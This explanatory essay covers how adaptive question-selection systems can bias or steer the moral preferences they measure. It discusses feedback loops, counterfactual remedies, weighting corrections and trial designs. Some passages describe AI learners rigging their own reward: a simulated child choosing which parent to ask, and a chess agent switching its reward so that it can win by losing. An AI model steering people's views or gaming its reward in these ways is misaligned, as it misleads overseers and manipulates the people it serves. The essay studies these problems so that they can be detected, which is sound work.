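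A feedback loop can make a small initial error much larger. Suppose the system always chooses the question order whose result is closer to its forecast, then moves the forecast halfway to that result. If its first forecast is 56%, which is closer to 70% than to 40%, it asks about the father first and raises its forecast to 63%, then to 66.5%, and eventually almost to 70%. If its first forecast is 54%, it asks about the long wait first and ends up near 40%. The system's forecasts look increasingly accurate in both cases, but a two-point difference in the first forecast has become a difference of about 30 points in what the hospital believes the public wants.

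Checking the overall percentage won't always reveal this kind of influence. Suppose 40% of people endorse the rule after either order, 15% endorse it only if the father comes first, another 15% only if the long wait comes first, and 30% never endorse it. The total is 55% either way, so the process is not riggable, but the order decides the recorded view of 30% of people. That wouldn't matter to a hospital that wanted only the total, but a program that models each person separately would get many of them wrong.

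The usual calculation of expected information gain does not reward steering, because it assumes that a person's weights stay the same whatever the program asks. The incentive appears when developers train or adjust the system according to its results, such as how certain it is at the end or how well it predicted the answers. A developer who tries several question orders by hand and keeps the one that leaves the model most certain would create the same problem without any training. A system with no incentive to steer can still steer people by accident, because order effects do not depend on why the system chose the order.

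### The counterfactual remedy

Armstrong and colleagues propose making the learner's goal depend on what would have happened without its influence. In their example, a system that must maximise the reward written in an envelope an hour from now can write its own message. If it must instead maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the system on, it gains nothing by writing one.

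To apply this, the designers pick a default way of acting and define the correct conclusion as the one the learning process would have reached under that default. The system's actions then serve only to find out what that conclusion would have been. In the simulation, the default was to ask the mother. When her answer was already known to be "banker", the corrected learner no longer made a pointless detour, and when it was known to be "doctor", the learner went for the stethoscope. When each parent was equally likely to choose either career, the original learner asked the father because he was closer. Scored by what the mother would have said, it averaged 2.45, compared with 5.0 for the corrected learner.

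In the kidney example, the default could be to toss a coin for each person to decide the order. The correct total would then be 55%, halfway between 70% and 40%, and the system would gain nothing by always starting with the father.

The effect of question order is harder to measure in real people than in the simulation, where the designers knew what the mother would say. Nobody can observe how a real person would have answered if the questions had come in another order. Once someone has judged the case of the father of three, they can't judge the long wait as their first case. A separate group given the default order can show how the population would have answered, but not how each individual would have.

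Somebody also has to choose the default. The simulation defines the mother's answer as correct, but no similar definition is available for moral questions. Tossing a coin gives both orders an equal chance, but it doesn't show that 55% is what people really think. If the researchers had written three pairs of patients instead of two, the average over all orders might have been different.

A fixed default can also exclude changes of mind that are made for good reasons. Suppose a well-chosen question prompts someone to consider for the first time how long patients suffer while they wait, and their view changes. If the default interview would not have raised this, the system has to ignore the new view, even if the person would endorse it on reflection. Distinguishing such changes from steering requires evidence about people's reasons, which the formal definition does not include.

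Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy requires designers to decide a lot in advance. They argue that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. A hospital, however, would want to be able to correct a survey that went wrong. The designers also have to define precisely what counts as asking a question.

The remedy changes what the system gains from steering, but it doesn't undo the influence on people who have already answered. A participant who saw the father first may leave the interview with a different view of dependents, even if the system adjusts its total to 55%.

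## Correcting for selection and testing for steering

A program that searches for divisive questions can give a false picture of what people think, because the questions it asks are not typical. It can also change what people think. Arithmetic can correct the false picture if the program has kept the right records. Finding out whether the program changed people's minds takes an experiment, and even a clear result doesn't show whether the change was bad.

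### Weighting the answers

Suppose a health authority has 1,000 scenarios about kidneys. On 100 of them, 50% of people dissent from its current policy, and on the other 900 only 5% do, so average dissent is 9.5%. A program selects 80 of the divisive scenarios and 20 of the settled ones, and collects one answer to each. Raw dissent will be about 41%, more than four times the true figure.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by giving each answer a weight of 1 divided by the chance that the program would ask that question. A divisive scenario had an 80% chance of selection, so its answer gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. A settled scenario had a 20 in 900 chance, so its answer gets a weight of 45 and represents 44 other scenarios that the program left out.

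(80 × 1.25 × 50% + 20 × 45 × 5%) ÷ 1,000 = 9.5%

*Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety data in drug discovery, lists three conditions for correcting for selection. Researchers must know or estimate the selection probabilities, every item must have had some chance of selection, and selection must not depend on the answer in ways they haven't accounted for. A program that picks questions at random and records the probabilities can meet the first condition exactly. But participants can violate the third, for instance if people who think it is wrong to rank patients at all skip the questions that require it.

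In active learning, the probabilities also change after every answer, and the program does not repeat a question. Ordinary weights then give the wrong average. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights that give the right one:

weight = 1 + (N − M) ÷ (N − m) × (1 ÷ ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

N is the number of scenarios, M is how many the program will ask about, m is the question's place in the sequence, and q is the probability that the program would choose that question at that point. If every remaining question is equally likely, each weight is 1. If the first question instead has an 80% chance of being divisive, each divisive scenario has a q of 0.008 and a weight of 0.21, while each settled one has a q of about 0.0002 and a weight of 4.15.

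### Questions that could never come up

Weighting can't make up for questions that the program had no chance of asking. If it asks only about the 100 divisive scenarios, the formula gives 5% instead of 9.5%, because the other 900 contribute nothing. Dividing by the sum of the weights, a common alternative, gives 50%. Researchers can't tell from the answers alone which figure is closer to the truth. *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* (2026) warns that when unmeasured factors drive selection, weighting still changes the estimates and can mislead researchers into thinking they have removed the bias.

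This is a practical problem for the selection rules described earlier, because BALD and the boundary rule always pick the candidate with the best score, which gives every other candidate a probability of zero at that moment. Farquhar and colleagues suggest either picking at random with probabilities that rise with the score, or following the usual rule most of the time and occasionally choosing a completely random question. If one question in ten is random, no answer needs a weight above about 10, but if only one in a hundred is, some weights could reach about 100.

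Researchers who did not record the probabilities have to estimate them, which can work badly. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examined tests of whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Such tests often use only problems that the model solved correctly. The researchers knew that the pass rate on all problems was 50.7%, so they could check how well weighting recovered it. Weights based on the number of steps in each problem gave 56.4%, which removed only 23% of the error caused by using only correctly solved problems.

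### The cost of large weights

Large weights also make the estimate less precise. The expected number of dissenters is one among the 20 answers to settled scenarios and 40 among the other answers, which gives a weighted estimate of 9.5%. Each dissenter on a settled scenario adds 4.5 percentage points. If the other 40 stay the same, the estimate is 5% when the settled scenarios have no dissenters, which has a 36% chance, and 14% when they have two.

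A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 1,000² ÷ (80 × 1.25² + 20 × 45²), or about 25 answers out of 100. That figure is too low because the formula assumes that all answers are equally variable, whereas the large weights belong to scenarios on which people mostly agree. The 100 answers are about as precise as 44 answers to randomly chosen scenarios.

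A milder preference for divisive scenarios avoids the loss.

| Divisive and settled scenarios asked about | Raw dissent | Weights | Weighted dissent | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 20 | 41% | 1.25 and 45 | 9.5% | 8.7 points |
| 10 and 90 (same proportions as the full list) | 9.5% | 10 and 10 | 9.5% | 5.1 points |
| 20 and 80 | 14% | 5 and 11.25 | 9.5% | 4.8 points |

Farquhar and colleagues likewise found that weighted estimates could vary less than unweighted ones when the selection rule suited the purpose. But the gain in the last row is small, so an authority that only wants to know average dissent might as well choose scenarios at random. The reason to select divisive scenarios is to learn about the divisions.

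Correcting the bias does not always produce a better model of people's choices. When Farquhar and colleagues fitted a straight line to curved data, weighting brought the line close to the one they would have drawn with all the data. But weighting slightly worsened a neural network they trained to recognise handwritten digits, because the network tended to fit its training examples too closely and the selection bias had offset part of that error.

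A weighted sum of patients' features is more like the straight line because it cannot fit every way of deciding, so the program's choice of questions affects where it fits well. The physicist David MacKay argued in 1992 that a Bayesian program needs no correction, since an answer carries the same information whatever the reason for asking. His argument assumes that the model can represent how the person decides, but half of the people Keswani's team interviewed about kidneys used features in ways that a weighted sum cannot represent.

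### A trial of the questions themselves

Weighting corrects for which questions the program asked, not for how they affected the people who answered. If 30 questions about dependents have changed someone's view, the weighted average will include the changed view. Existing experiments give only indirect evidence about this. Schwitzgebel and Cushman varied the order of a few fixed cases, and the chatbot in Hong Kong was trying to persuade people. A trial of question selection would compare groups like these:

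| Group | What participants answer first |
|---|---|
| No questions | Nothing about morality; they do puzzles for the same length of time |
| Random | 40 questions picked at random, in random order |
| Selected | 40 questions that the program picks in the light of their answers |
| Shuffled | 40 questions that the program picked for somebody in the selected group, in random order |

Everyone then answers the same 12 final questions, also in random order, and answers them again about three weeks later. The researchers should write the final questions before the trial starts and keep them out of the earlier sets. These questions should cover both features the program tends to ask about and features it tends to ignore.

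People must be assigned to groups at random. This avoids the problem that drifting ratings caused in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. It also removes the need for an initial questionnaire, which could itself influence people.

The trial would need to be much larger than the one in Hong Kong, whose sample of 53 was planned to detect large effects. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between two groups takes about 390 people in each. In Hong Kong, 11% of participants did not come back for the retest, and at that rate each group would need to start with about 440.

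The table below gives invented results for one final question, whether patients with dependents should have priority.

| Group | Endorse the rule at once | Endorse it three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 54% | 54% |
| Random | 55% | 54% |
| Selected | 67% | 65% |
| Shuffled | 58% | 56% |

With about 390 people per group, the margin of error on a difference is 7 points. The 12-point gap between the selected and random groups would therefore be good evidence that the program had changed people's views, and the retest would show that the change lasted. Because the shuffled group saw the same questions as the selected group but its views changed much less, most of the effect would come from the order of the questions or from how the program fitted them to each person's answers. A further group given somebody else's questions in their original order could separate those two causes.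 If the shuffled group had also reached 67%, the most likely cause would be that the questions drew attention to dependents.

Even if the two groups have equal averages, the program could have pushed people in opposite directions. To check, the researchers can count how many of the final questions each person answers in favour of patients with dependents. If these counts are more spread out in the selected group than in the random group, the program has probably pushed people apart.

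Even a clear result would not identify which individuals had changed. It also would not make 55% the true level of support, since a different list of random questions might have produced another figure. A one-session trial cannot measure a feedback loop that builds up over months of surveys. Most importantly, a change counts as steering only if the selection of questions caused it and people would reject the reasons for it, and the trial can show only the first.

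*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far a system may shift people's preferences, both in total and in any one step. A hospital could use the trial to apply such a limit, for example by withdrawing any program that moved support for a rule by more than five points. But a limit on the amount of change doesn't distinguish between changes caused by good arguments and those caused by tricks. It also requires a baseline, and *Constructive Alignment* notes that the right one depends on the context. In education, it might be the influence of a human tutor.

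### When a change of mind is legitimate

Reflection is supposed to change minds. The extra 12 points in the example might come from people who felt they had to be consistent with a hasty early answer, or from people who had never before considered what happens to a patient's children. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that a system that serves people's current preferences may still manipulate them, and that preventing this requires distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate changes in their values. Three tests could help to make this distinction.

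One test is whether people endorse the change in hindsight. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses a version of this test to classify real conversations with AI systems. Signs of distortion include users later saying they felt talked into a moral position or resenting that they deferred to the AI. Regret counts only if the user explicitly links it to something the AI did. These rules prevent many false alarms, but they miss everyone who never notices the influence.

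People who have been successfully steered also tend to pass this test. If the questions convince someone that dependents matter most, that person will probably look back on the questions as good ones. So will someone who saw the questions in a different order and became convinced of the opposite. So while later regret is good evidence of steering, its absence is only weak evidence that a change was legitimate.

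Another test is whether people reach the same view by different routes. If support for the rule ends up at 60% whichever questions come first, the order did not decide the result. In *A model of path-dependence in decisions over multiple propositions* (2004), the philosopher Christian List studied decisions in which earlier conclusions constrain later ones. He proved that the outcome depends on the order only if the person or group violates certain requirements of rationality. For groups, such violations can be unavoidable even when every member is consistent, as in this example of a committee with three members:

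| | Do patient A's dependents give A a strong claim? | If they do, should A get the kidney? | Should A get the kidney? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on the columns from left to right, its first two decisions commit it to giving A the kidney. If it starts with the last column, A does not get the kidney, and the committee then has to reject one of the other two statements to stay consistent. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore decide the result without changing anybody's mind. List also concludes that path dependence leaves decisions open to strategic agenda setting.

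Gold and List (2004) apply the model to individuals in *Framing as Path Dependence*. They argue that the wording of a question can change a person's answer by changing the order in which the person considers the background issues. This suggests showing people all their answers at the end of a survey and letting them revise any of them, so that an early answer no longer binds the later ones.

### Reflection can end in different places

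People who revise their views freely may still not reach the same view. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, simulated Rawls's method of adjusting judgments and principles until they fit together. One example starts with three judgments: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander may divert a trolley from five people to one, and nobody may push a man in front of the trolley. The simulated person adopts the simple principle that it is wrong to kill one person to save five, which fits the first and third judgments, and gives up the second because it contradicts the principle. Someone else could keep the second judgment and look for another principle.

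The program scored each combination of judgments and principles by how well they fitted together (55% of the score), how simple and far-reaching the principles were (35%), and how close the judgments stayed to the original ones (10%). Freivogel ran it from 26,000 starting points, with randomly generated arguments linking seven abstract sentences. Of these runs, 13,621 reached at least one full equilibrium, and in 23% of those the same starting point could lead to different equilibria.

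Agreement between people was rarer. Freivogel compared 2,444 pairs of simulated people who accepted the same arguments but began with different judgments, and who each had a single end point. Only 27% of the pairs reached the same end point. Baumgaertner and Lassiter used a similar model in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023) and found it surprisingly hard for a community to settle on a few equilibria, even though every member was certain to reach one.

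But reflection brought the views of Freivogel's simulated people closer together. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% to 31%. In a second set of simulations, which covered every possible starting point, a median of 870 sets of judgments reached equilibrium, and they ended in only 22 different places. Reflection therefore ruled out most positions but left more than one. In this model, the order of adjustments mattered only when two options had equal scores, and the simulated people never talked to each other. The order probably matters more in real reflection, although discussion could also bring people together.

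The same difficulty affects proposals to predict what people would think under ideal conditions. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed such a prediction as the goal for a powerful AI. According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and would look for desires that converge. Yudkowsky recognised that the predictions might not converge, and used "spread" to mean unpredictability in a person's extrapolated wishes. If the order in which people learn things affects what they conclude, a system that picks one order for its prediction also picks the conclusion.

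More information may not solve this. Norlin (1995) reviews an argument by the philosopher Connie Rosati against defining a person's good as what a fully informed version of them would want. Rosati argues that this fully informed adviser would have to be so adaptable, in order to appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of indifference to others, that they would have no personality left to prefer either. Norlin replies that she has not shown such an adviser to be impossible, and that the objection does not apply to a more modest standard, such as knowing everything the person is capable of knowing. A survey needs only the modest standard, but it still has to present the information in some order.

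The hospital also needs a reason to give reflective answers more authority than quick ones. *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post, quotes an analogy by the philosopher David Enoch. We charge a watch's battery because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, we would not have this reason to keep it in good order. Similarly, if moral questions have answers that do not depend on what we think, careful reflection makes sense as a way to find them, and if people reach different answers, some of them are wrong. If people's reflective judgments make things right, the hospital needs another reason to prefer one way of reflecting over another. It could use the participants' own views about what is a fair way to make up their minds.

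Openness about the method is therefore a useful third test. At the retest, the researchers could tell a random half of the selected group how the program chose its questions and which way it tended to move people's views, then ask the whole group to answer again. If support for the rule fell from 65% to 56% among those who heard the explanation and stayed the same among the rest, many people would have rejected the change in their views once they knew its cause.

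If support did not fall after disclosure, people might have endorsed the change or been unable to reverse it. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* cites an experiment in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after a warning about the bias. Disclosure is therefore better for detecting steering than for preventing it.

A change of view is suspect if people regret it, if it depends on the order of the questions, or if it disappears after disclosure. When different orders lead to different views and people stand by both after learning this, the hospital has no neutral way to choose between them. It should then publish the range, such as 55% to 67%, and treat the question as unsettled.

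### Who picks the questions

Organisers can also make steering harder by changing who controls the questions and who can check them. Polis already publishes its selection rule, so anyone can work out that it favours statements that many people accept. But to correct the results, organisers would also need to release, along with the answers, the probability of each question when the program chose it. Farquhar's weights require these probabilities, which in Polis depend on all the votes cast before that point.

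Organisers can also let participants add questions, as has been tested in Polis and wiki surveys. Weighting cannot make up for missing questions, because a question that nobody has written has no chance of selection. Moderators can partly undo this benefit by rejecting submissions. In Taiwan's discussion of Uber, they removed about half of the statements. Organisers should therefore publish the rejected statements too, unless they are abusive or reveal private information.

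The remaining check is to separate the body that picks the questions from the one that gains from the answers. The simulated child in the work by Armstrong and colleagues had a reason to rig the career advice it received because it both chose which parent to ask and collected the reward. A body with no stake in the answers would not have that reason.

Organisers have tried this only in part. The advisory committee of a deliberative poll checks the briefing but does not run the event. In its collective alignment project, OpenAI chose the requests and used the answers to revise its specification. Landemore's independent global assembly is still a proposal.

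An outside auditor should check individual records as well as totals. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin toss will decide which colour it plays, and it will earn a reward if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can switch the reward to the other colour. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the rewarded one, so the switch doesn't change the averages. But the agent benefits, because it can now earn the reward by losing on purpose, which is easier than winning.

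A hospital could adopt a modest version of these checks without waiting for a new institution. It could have a university ask one participant in ten only randomly chosen questions, and then the same final questions as everyone else. In a survey of 5,000 people, those 500 participants would provide an estimate that needs no weights, and comparing their final answers with everyone else's would reveal a shift of about seven percentage points or more.
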